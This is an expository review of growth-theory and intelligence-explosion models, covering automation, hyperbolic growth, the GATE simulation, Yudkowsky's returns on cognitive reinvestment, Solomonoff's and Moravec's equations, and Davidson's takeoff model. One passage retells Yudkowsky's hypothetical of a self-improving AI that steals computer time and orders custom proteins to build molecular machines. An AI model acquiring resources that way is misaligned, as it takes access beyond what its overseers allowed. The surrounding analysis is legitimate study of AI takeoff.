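The economist Joseph Zeira proposed a related model in 1998, which treats automation as ongoing since the industrial revolution. Output depends on many tasks. Each task needs a worker until someone automates it, after which a machine can do it. When firms divide workers and machines sensibly among the tasks, the result is again Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), but α now measures how much of the work machines do.

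Automation raises growth in this model because capital grows along with output. If technology improves at rate g, then in the long run

growth of output per worker = g / (1 − α)

If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent a year when machines do a third of the work, 3 per cent when they do two thirds, and 10 per cent when they do nine tenths. When machines do all the work (α = 1), the formula breaks down and the model becomes Y = A · K.

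This view implies that two centuries of automation should have steadily raised both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. But in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones, which keeps α constant.

Zeira set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, but Aghion and colleagues set it below 1, so that plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Let f be the fraction of tasks that machines do. Each automated task gets K/f machines and each remaining task gets L/(1−f) workers. Automating one more task spreads machines more thinly but concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Output rises because machines are plentiful and workers are scarce.

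In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year and nothing else improves. Growth is steady, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third even as f approaches 100 per cent. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without a jump in growth. Full automation is different because no task still needs scarce workers, and output becomes proportional to capital.

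Trammell and Korinek describe another way to reach this kind of growth, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If firms can automate tasks faster than they can build machines to do them, machines become the scarce input. People and machines then do the same tasks, and an extra machine is worth as much as an extra worker. While that lasts, growth follows Y = A · K even though some tasks still need people. Growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines take over the last tasks, and Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough to model this with confidence.

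### Automating production and automating research

The jump in growth described so far comes from automating production, and Trammell and Korinek find that it survives many changes to the model.

Automating research alone gives less. Suppose people still do all the production, so that output and capital grow in step with A · L, while machines take over research. Research effort R is then proportional to K, and the ideas production function becomes

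(dA/dt)/A = K^λ · A^(−β), which is proportional to L^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machine researchers. With a constant population, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the American economy, well below 1. At that ratio, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

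This comparison leaves out a temporary burst of growth. The United States spends less than 2 per cent of its output on information-processing equipment, so firms could greatly expand machine research before a shortage of human workers in production held them back. The estimate of one third may also be too low for automated research, because returns look much better in computer chips and AI software, and a network of sectors can combine such returns.

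If machines take over both production and research, the two feedback loops reinforce each other. Output is used to build machines that produce more output and machines that improve A. In this model, growth is then hyperbolic no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, unless land or another fixed resource limits it.

### The case for tenfold growth

A jump in growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year would be large by historical standards, but Erdil and Besiroglu consider growth above 30 per cent a year. Their review sets out three arguments for it and nine against.

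One argument for this view uses the combined loop. If Y = A · K^α and higher output also funds more research, growth is hyperbolic whenever α + λ/β is greater than 1. With λ/β at 0.32, α need only exceed 0.68. α would be 1 if capital could replace every other input, so the condition can hold even if some inputs are in fixed supply.

Another argument requires only cheap machine workers, not technological progress. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 · s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They guess that the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second and estimate that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 per cent would be enough. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and East Asian countries have saved more.

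This calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and the estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If matching the brain took 10^16 operations a second, the hardware would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Falling hardware prices would offset this tenfold increase in about eight years if they kept halving every two and a half. But the calculation also leaves out robot bodies and the effect of huge demand on chip prices, which could raise the cost.

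Erdil and Besiroglu also raise the problem that demand may limit growth. When the human population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want houses and food. Machine workers don't need houses or food, so the existing population would have to consume all the extra output. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest residents of their own country would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

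The remaining argument concerns a one-off rise in output. Suppose machines can do 90 per cent of tasks in almost unlimited quantities, people concentrate on the other 10 per cent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output rises 100-fold and then levels off. Growth averages 58 per cent a year if this takes ten years and 12 per cent if it takes forty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument because nobody knows how long the change would take or how many tasks would stay human.

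They rate each of the nine objections as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent growth above 30 per cent. Even so, they put the chance of such growth this century at about even, given AI that can do nearly all work. Nine small chances of failure can add up to a large one. They argue, however, that the objections overlap. Machines that proved good at overcoming one obstacle would probably be good at overcoming others.

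### The GATE simulation

The most detailed version of this view is *GATE* (2025), a computer simulation from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Its authors include Erdil and Besiroglu, so it is not an independent check on their review. In the simulation, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power trains AI systems and runs them as digital workers. These workers raise output, which pays for more investment. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub singled out one realistic feature, that better chip designs improve only newly built hardware, while better software improves all hardware at once.

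In *GATE*, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training makes about the same additional share of tasks automatable, until machines can do everything. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and the production function also has a fixed input, such as land. Technology outside AI stays constant, so all the extra growth comes from more capital and more digital workers. *GATE* explains that letting AI improve technology in general would often make growth hyperbolic, which its method can't easily handle.

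Epoch AI reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year while automation is under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent. They then assume that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, that developers capture only part of the value of their research, and that workers who lose a task cannot move to another. Even with these obstacles, growth is 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

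The simulation does badly on the near future, however. Its optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far above actual spending. The obstacles reduce this only to about 15 per cent of output. The simulation also produces growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They take the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

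A simpler explanation is that the model overstates what investment can achieve. In GATE, software alone can replace people in every task, including physical ones, and a single planner makes all the decisions, knowing what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI does not offer the results as forecasts. The results show that a standard growth model can produce very fast growth well before full automation, but the investment gap is a good reason to distrust the dates and percentages.

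Other simulations give smaller effects. One by the research organisation RAND, covering 2025 to 2045, suggests that adopting AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. That would still more than double growth in a rich country.

### Land, energy, saving and regulation

One objection is that the supply of land would stay fixed even if machines replaced workers. Trammell and Korinek answer it with a version of Zeira's formula. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today. If machines replaced labour and resources kept a 5 per cent share, α would rise to 0.95 and growth would settle at g/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the rate of technological progress. With technology improving by 1 per cent a year, output would grow by 20 per cent a year. Land would stop growth from accelerating, but growth would still be about ten times today's rate.

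This answer assumes that the resource share stays small. If land or energy were hard to replace, its share would climb towards 100 per cent as machines multiplied, and growth would slow to the rate at which people or machines learned to use it more efficiently. Such a limit must exist, but Trammell and Korinek think it is far off, because the resource share isn't noticeably rising and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

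Erdil and Besiroglu add that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow almost 70-fold before space ran out. Growth of 30 per cent a year would fill that space in only 16 years, so land seems to limit how long such growth could last more than whether it could start.

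Some other bottleneck might appear first. Growth rates rose about thirtyfold between the farming era and the point where population growth became the limit. From this one case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40 per cent chance of meeting a new bottleneck before growth rises another tenfold. They think the true chance is lower, partly because returns to labour and capital together seem to be well above the 0.68 that their model needs, and partly because a growing stock of machine workers could raise growth for a while even if some other input ran short. Besides land and energy, they find capital the most plausible bottleneck, because factories and equipment take time to build. Even when China was catching up with countries whose technology it could copy, it sustained growth of only about 10 per cent a year and peaked at about 15 per cent, half the rate that a tenfold rise requires.

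In the growth formula, growth depends directly on the saving rate. If people saved 10 per cent of their income instead of 25, the economy that produces 2 per unit of capital would grow by 15 per cent instead of 45, and the one that produces 0.5 wouldn't grow at all. People might save less if they expected to be much richer soon. But automation would raise the return on saving and shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who save more. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating while technology keeps improving.

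Regulation is harder to model mathematically. Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades in every major country, because a government that kept them would give up so much money and military power. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, yet smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s.

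That case shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners who want it. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology at home, where voters may want to protect their own jobs. Rules that reserve certain work for people would also be easier to enforce than limits on software, because a hospital or a court can't operate in secret. Regulation therefore seems a stronger objection than land or energy, at least for the first decades.

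### More machines or smarter ones

Like an intelligence explosion, the growth in these models comes from a feedback loop in which machines help make more or better machines. In both cases, the loop runs faster once human labor no longer limits it.

But the capability of machines, C, doesn't appear in Y = A · K. In this model, the millionth machine worker is exactly as able as the first, and an economy could double every 18 months while running the same software throughout. Yudkowsky makes this point about Hanson's paper, saying it doesn't model an agent smarter than any human or consider whether such an agent could invent smarter ones.

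The loop also depends on factories and construction, so it can't go faster than people or machines can build. Software improves in GATE, but the research must be funded from economic output. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000 per cent. The simulation can't produce a burst of self-improvement inside a data centre while the economy outside changes little.

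Leaving intelligence out may make the growth estimates too low. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence among the questions that could change their conclusions. They suggest that a brain twice as large might be worth four times as much, a rough intuition they admit may be naive. If the same held for machines, a firm with a fixed amount of hardware would get more value from running a few large minds than many human-sized ones, and counting machine workers would leave out much of what the hardware could do.

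## The view that an intelligence explosion needs its own model

Yudkowsky applies his objection about Hanson's machine workers to earlier formal work in general. He says that work dealt with economic speedups but never with minds that design better minds. Sandberg had already suggested that modelling such minds might be the hardest problem in the field, because it seems to require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least of the limits on their growth.

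Yudkowsky finds one quantity missing, the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much intelligence a system gains for the intelligence it puts into improving itself. A system can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which makes it more intelligent. An explosion needs that return to stay high until the system is far beyond human ability.

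He deliberately defines intelligence loosely, as whatever lets brains play chess, price bonds and work out gravity by observing the sky. He argues that a stricter definition would already assume part of an answer. This is a fair way to pose the problem, but it leaves no unit for measuring the return.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky illustrates the possible returns with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, each round has more neutrons than the last.

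Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, so the neutrons needed about 1,150 rounds to double. This took two minutes, because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of a round as well as on the return from it. Any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, but the growth is faster when k is larger. Ten rounds at k = 1.1 multiply the starting amount by 2.6, while ten rounds at 2.3, roughly the value in a nuclear explosion, multiply it by about 4,100.

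Yudkowsky then describes three futures for AI. If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". On many search problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts in w units of work might gain only log(w). If w is a million, the gain is about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 raises the next gain by only about 0.000014 units. In this future, firms could build artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann but wouldn't, because millions of them would achieve only slightly more than one.

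If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which growth rises gradually as machines take over more of the thinking. The world economy already consists of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially. The argument is that replacing brains with chips doesn't change this pattern, and that any one AI contributes a tiny share of progress in AI. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

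An intelligence explosion requires k to be far above 1 and the rounds to be short. The AI rewrites its own code, or buys or steals time on existing computers, and reinvests the gains without waiting for new chip factories. In Yudkowsky's illustration, it eventually works out how to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom-made ones by email and uses them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and no such machines followed. This suggests that going from prediction to construction is harder than the illustration implies, but it doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that wasn't designed to build anything.

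Yudkowsky thinks a machine much less intelligent than Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an explosion, because natural selection produced human brains without any foresight. He guesses that the starting point is well above a program that only optimises other programs, but well below a von Neumann who thinks faster and can work on many things at once. Extra hardware alone might push k from below 1 to above it, since a better algorithm helps more on a bigger computer.

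### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treated Good's argument as a claim about successive generations of machines. In a 2012 reply to commentators, he identified the key issue as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

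If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence doubles in a little over seven generations and rises a hundredfold in 49. If every generation takes a year, this is ordinary exponential growth, and the hundredfold rise takes about half a century. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes the previous one's time divided by 1.1, because its designers work faster, infinitely many generations fit into 11 years. Proportional gains therefore produce a singularity if generation times shrink in this way, but not if they stay constant.

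The thesis fails if the gains shrink from one generation to the next, as in the earlier example of gains that keep halving. It also fails if a more intelligent system isn't a correspondingly better designer. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad points out that Chalmers argues for the thesis only briefly. Yudkowsky raises in effect the same issue when he treats the return on reinvestment as something to estimate.

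### Solomonoff's equations

Some equations for this kind of loop did exist. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) imagined a machine that could solve problems about as well as a human scientist. The first one would be expensive to train but cheap to copy, so machines would soon greatly increase the number of computer scientists.

In this model only, C is the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and R is yearly spending on machines. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both C and x equal 1 at the start. Then

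dC/dt = R · x

(dx/dt)/x = a · C

The first equation describes how money buys machine researchers. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with only human researchers, so a = ln 2/4, or about 0.173. Once machines double the number of researchers, the cost halves every two years.

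Since dx/dt = a · C · x, dividing by the first equation gives dx/dC = a · C/R. Integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + a(C² − 1)/(2R), and putting this back into the first equation gives

dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R

The C² term makes growth hyperbolic, and any positive R leads to a singularity. By direct integration, the singularity comes after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.4 years if R is 0.01. Solomonoff's essay gives slightly higher figures of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, which Sandberg repeats.

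At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff's scenario was closer to R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. At R = 0.1, C doubles after 5.3 years, reaches 10 after 9.8 years and reaches 100 only about six weeks before the singularity. Solomonoff didn't expect C to become infinite, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely.

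Solomonoff's second equation is the ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, the same values as in Romer's model. Solomonoff adds that money can buy researchers, and that each dollar buys more of them as research advances. If research gets harder (β > 0), the model still has a singularity as long as β stays below 1.

The machines in these equations become more numerous but not smarter. Solomonoff noticed this after finishing the essay and suggested in an afterthought that a machine with n times the capacity would produce much more than n times the scientific output. Its parts could share every detail of their thinking, while separate scientists share little more than words. He wrote that it was better to have "two experts in the same head", but he didn't add this effect to the equations.

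### Computers that speed up their own designers

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the loop to two variables. Let A be knowledge and T be computing power, and suppose that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power:

T = e^A

If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, dA/dt = 1 and T grows exponentially. This is Moore's law, the long-running trend for computer chips to improve at a roughly constant percentage rate. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Then dA/dt = T, which implies

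dT/dt = T²

This is the hyperbolic case, β = −1. Moravec also considered a version in which people keep working alongside the computers, so that dA/dt = 1 + T, and it still produced a singularity.

Yudkowsky gives a simpler version. Human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and the whole series adds up to 36 months. This total assumes that the researchers move to faster hardware only at the end of each doubling. If they upgrade continuously, as in Moravec's equation, the singularity comes after about 26 months.

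Moravec doubted his own first equation because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge also takes computing power. Only some inventions multiply one another's effects, as when one halves the work a program has to do and another doubles the speed of the chip. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If T is only proportional to A, growth is exponential, but if T is proportional to A², growth again reaches a singularity.

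In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. The equation dA/dt = A · (1 + log A) gives double-exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's model, with no singularity. Squaring the term in brackets is enough to produce one. Nobody could tell such similar curves apart in real data on research, so a singularity in the equations is weak evidence about the world.

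The mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec* contains two early objections. Hal Finney argued that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and growing numbers of computers and people would be harder to coordinate. Another participant thought the more serious problem was that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research". That criticism of the equations seems fair, since they are growth models with computers in place of researchers.

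Yudkowsky doesn't rely on them either. He once found the series persuasive but came to doubt that Moore's law would matter much to an intelligence explosion. New chips take years to make and require factories, so an AI would first look for gains from better software or rented hardware. He keeps the series as an illustration because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

### Why a trend might break when the researchers change

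Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Human engineers working at human speed produced the trend, so he would expect faster engineers to produce a faster one.

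His objection is a version of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. While the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasting the effects of a new policy requires modelling the preferences and constraints behind people's behaviour, because a pattern that depends on the old policy may not last.

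Yudkowsky treats human intelligence as the old policy, since people with much the same brains produced every past trend in chips, science and output. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he sees no physical reason why a mind couldn't think a million times faster. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death would take it about 21 hours. He thinks it would be strange if it still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

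Someone who trusts trends can reply that people can count the transistors on a chip but have never measured the "difficulty" of inventing one. Hanson prefers the outside view for this reason. He said that new abstractions should first prove useful on familiar matters where people can check them, and he called the distant future "just the wrong place to try new things". He could base his own model of copied workers on what people know about human workers, but nobody had data on minds that redesign themselves.

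Yudkowsky answers that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping closely resembles last year's. He argues that the outside view works less well for something that differs from every past case more than those cases differ from one another. He concedes that a complicated model is hard to fit to a few observations and can go wrong in many places.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both have a point. The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect trends to change when the researchers do, but not to expect a change of any particular size. Economists in the 1970s could watch the Phillips curve move, while Yudkowsky had no comparable break to point to. The size of the change also depends on the quantities that Hanson didn't trust.

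Yudkowsky argues that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would also have prevented human engineers from making exponential progress, which they did make. That would follow if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But as he notes elsewhere in the paper, the chip-maker Intel kept increasing its research effort exponentially, and growing effort can offset growing difficulty.

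The ideas production function allows for this. While people do the research, chips improve at λ/β times the rate at which research effort grows. If chips then do the research, so that R rises in step with A, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. This is the case if chips improved faster than research effort grew in the human period. Yudkowsky reports that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment, though investment only approximates research effort because it includes the cost of building plants. On this rough evidence, the loop would accelerate, provided that the faster researchers didn't have to wait for factories and experiments.

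### More, faster, larger and better minds

An AI developer with a fixed amount of computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky ranks the gains informally:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

He puts speed above quantity because some discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity. Ten people working for ten years usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one year. The same asymmetry exists in computing, where one fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but many slow ones can't always replace it.

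Astronomers who thought twice as fast might not make discoveries any faster, because they would still have to wait for telescopes. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that tired researchers hold them back more than scarce equipment does. But laboratories have little reason to buy faster equipment while people think slowly, so his reply doesn't settle what would limit much faster researchers.

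The argument for size resembles Solomonoff's afterthought. If someone splits a computer into ten parts that can exchange only a little information, the parts do no better than the whole on any problem and much worse on many. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 internet chess match between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people combine their brainpower inefficiently, but added in a footnote that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially.

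Quality comes first in the ranking because no number of chimpanzees can do a human scientist's work. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He also compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with less than a quarter as many calculations a second. A player with that rating advantage can expect to score about 95 per cent of the points. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from software, because the count of Deep Blue's calculations leaves out the work of its hundreds of specialised chess chips.

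The ranking is plausible, but it compares gains that come from different sources. A developer can increase quantity, and to some extent speed and size, by buying hardware. Better design has to come from research, so its return depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Chess programs show that design improvements can be large, but not how hard it would be to find the next one for a mind that already outperforms people.

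In response to a draft, Hanson objected to one inference that Yudkowsky drew from Hanson's model of copied workers. He wrote that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean its effect is negligible, and that any usable model has to leave something out. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought this model's result was predictably too low, because it included only quantity and left out speed, size and quality, which would all push growth upwards.

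### What the model would have to explain

Yudkowsky wants a model that starts from causes and not from the shape of a past curve. For chess, it would give playing strength as a function of computing power and the time that programmers spend improving the algorithms. It would keep the returns to number, speed, size and quality separate. And it would have to fit several records at once, even though they look very different:

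| Record | What happened | What a model has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Brains grew about fourfold, and later gains did not take ten times as long as earlier ones | Large gains in ability without exponentially more hardware |
| Chess hardware | Exponentially more computing power for the same program gave equal steps in rating | Falling returns to computing power alone |
| Chess software | Newer programs won with less computing power | Large returns to better algorithms |
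| Chip-making | Investment grew exponentially, and computing power grew faster still | Effort that can outpace rising difficulty |
| Science | The number of papers grew exponentially, while real progress, in Yudkowsky's impression, stayed roughly constant | Poor returns to adding people |

Yudkowsky sees no conflict among these. They measure returns to different kinds of investment, so it makes little sense to choose the one that most resembles AI and extend it.

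Yudkowsky's case for an explosion depends most on evolution. Natural selection kept testing small random changes and didn't become a better designer as brains improved, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took less time than the step before. An AI that improved itself would become a better designer at every step, which Yudkowsky calls folding the curve in on itself. He expects such a machine either to get stuck at a low level or to break through and improve faster and faster, with only a narrow range between the two.

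He also finds evidence in the growth of the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better algorithms had merely let a smaller brain do the same work, brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

One serious difficulty with this evidence is that competition among early humans may have come to depend much more on intelligence, so that each million years contained far more selection for it. Intelligence could then have risen steadily even if each unit of selection added less of it. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. Evolution would therefore have nearly stopped if useful mutations had come to have tiny benefits. But this sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit of a mutation,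 which could still add little intelligence. He accepts that a slight advantage in intelligence could bring a large reproductive benefit, for example if people compete for the cleverest mates.

The other difficulty is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge build up across many people and generations. A species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky doubts that all such thresholds are in the past, since people can't rewrite their own brains or move them onto new hardware. That makes further large gains possible, but it doesn't show that a machine would make them in quick succession.

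Because intelligence has no unit, whether the returns to evolution were rising, steady or falling depends on the scale used to measure it. A different scale can turn a flattening curve into a straight line. The relevant scale for an intelligence explosion is how much faster a mind can improve AI. Fossils don't record that, and Yudkowsky's paper doesn't propose a way to estimate it.

### How far the paper met its own standard

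Yudkowsky proposed to formalise the debate in three steps. The first is to write each position as a set of growth curves and specify which past observations rule out which curves. The second is to put all the positions into a common model. The third is to assign probabilities to the curves, update them on the evidence and calculate a forecast.

The paper doesn't complete the first step even for Yudkowsky's own position. It separates number, speed, size and quality, but has no equation that relates any of them to progress in AI. It discusses the historical records one by one without fitting a single model to them. Its k labels three scenarios that also differ in who makes the improvements and how quickly, and Yudkowsky gives no way to measure k. He acknowledges most of this. He calls the subject an open problem, expects the full project to take at least as much work as a doctoral thesis, and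 admits that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions.

Yudkowsky writes that he expects an explosion because history rules out most regular curves that don't lead to one. Unless those curves are written out, nobody can check how many history rules out, or whether a modest rise in difficulty would make the excluded ones fit. Sandberg thought that long-run historical data on the rate of change probably couldn't support or refute models of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's records are more useful than such data because they relate results to inputs, but most of them involve people or evolution improving something other than themselves.

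Chip-making data come closest to the evidence he asked for, since they measure both effort and progress. Yet the calculation for chips needs only the ideas production function, which economists already had. That function counts faster researchers as more researchers and has no separate term for better ones.

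## The view that standard growth theory can model it with feedback loops

Growth theory can produce a feedback loop without a separate term for better researchers. If AI does the research, making AI more efficient lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who can then make AI more efficient still. Several economists have modelled recursive self-improvement this way, starting from the ideas production function that Jones used for the whole economy.

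### When the product does the research

Suppose AI does all the work of improving AI, and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so research effort equals computing power times efficiency:

R = T · A

Substituting this into dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β) gives

dA/dt = T^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, because better software doesn't create more people. With AI researchers, the exponent is larger by λ because the workforce grows along with the technology. If computing power stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, exponential when the two are equal, and slower than exponential when λ is smaller.

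For example, suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and efficiency initially grows at a rate of 50 per cent a year. With a fixed team of people, efficiency is four times higher after four years, and its growth rate has halved. With AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers, efficiency is four times higher after two years and infinite after four. In both cases, a given rise in efficiency makes new ideas harder to find by the same amount.

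When λ is 1, progress accelerates if β is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. At β = 1 it takes twice as much, but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes the same time. If the next doubling needs only 1.5 times as much research, the doubled workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) combines the two parameters into r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

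Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had applied the same idea to computer hardware long before. Ord would call the result a "labour explosion", because A measures how cheaply AI can do research, not how clever it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) builds this distinction into a model.

The equation also keeps λ constant however large the workforce becomes, so doubling the number of AI researchers from one million to two million speeds up progress by the same percentage as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because there are only so many useful research tasks to work on at once. If λ falls as the workforce grows, growth could drop back below the dividing line even if β never changes.

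### Earlier models of automated research

Aghion and colleagues added machines to the ideas production function in a 2017 working paper. They divided research into many tasks, such as running experiments, sequencing genomes and analysing data, and set the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) below 1, as they did for goods production. If machines take over some tasks and automation then stops, the level of technology gets a one-off increase, but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

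Long-run growth rises if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding researchers. With σ at 0.5, automating 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year is equivalent to increasing the number of researchers by 4 per cent. At λ = 1 and β = 2, technology would then grow by 2 per cent a year with no added researchers, but that growth rate would stay constant.

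With σ at 1, partial automation can lead to a singularity. Let α be the share of production that machines do and f the share of research. With λ at 1, output reaches infinity in finite time if

f / ((1−α) · β) > 1

If β were below 1, it would be enough for machines to do half of production and half of research. At β = 3, close to the estimate for the American economy, machines would have to do more than two thirds of production even if they did all the research.

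The same paper reduces Good's claim to one equation, in which machine capability C grows at a rate proportional to C^(1+x) and explodes if x is above zero. The equation doesn't show what determines x. If efficiency can stand in for capability, the R = T · A step gives x = λ − β.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) simulates automated research to estimate how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The simulation combines economic models of automation with Ajeya Cotra's method for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, according to a mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

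Davidson measures progress by effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer can increase the effective compute of the largest training run by finding better algorithms, buying better chips or spending more. At each step, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do in the simulation. AI then does those tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. This speeds up research and raises output, which increases effective compute for the next step.

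Davidson's best guess is that doing all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 per cent of them. The time needed to cover this distance depends on what the calculation includes:

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more of the obstacles | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and output | 5 |
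| The same model with thousands of combinations of guesses (median) | 3 |

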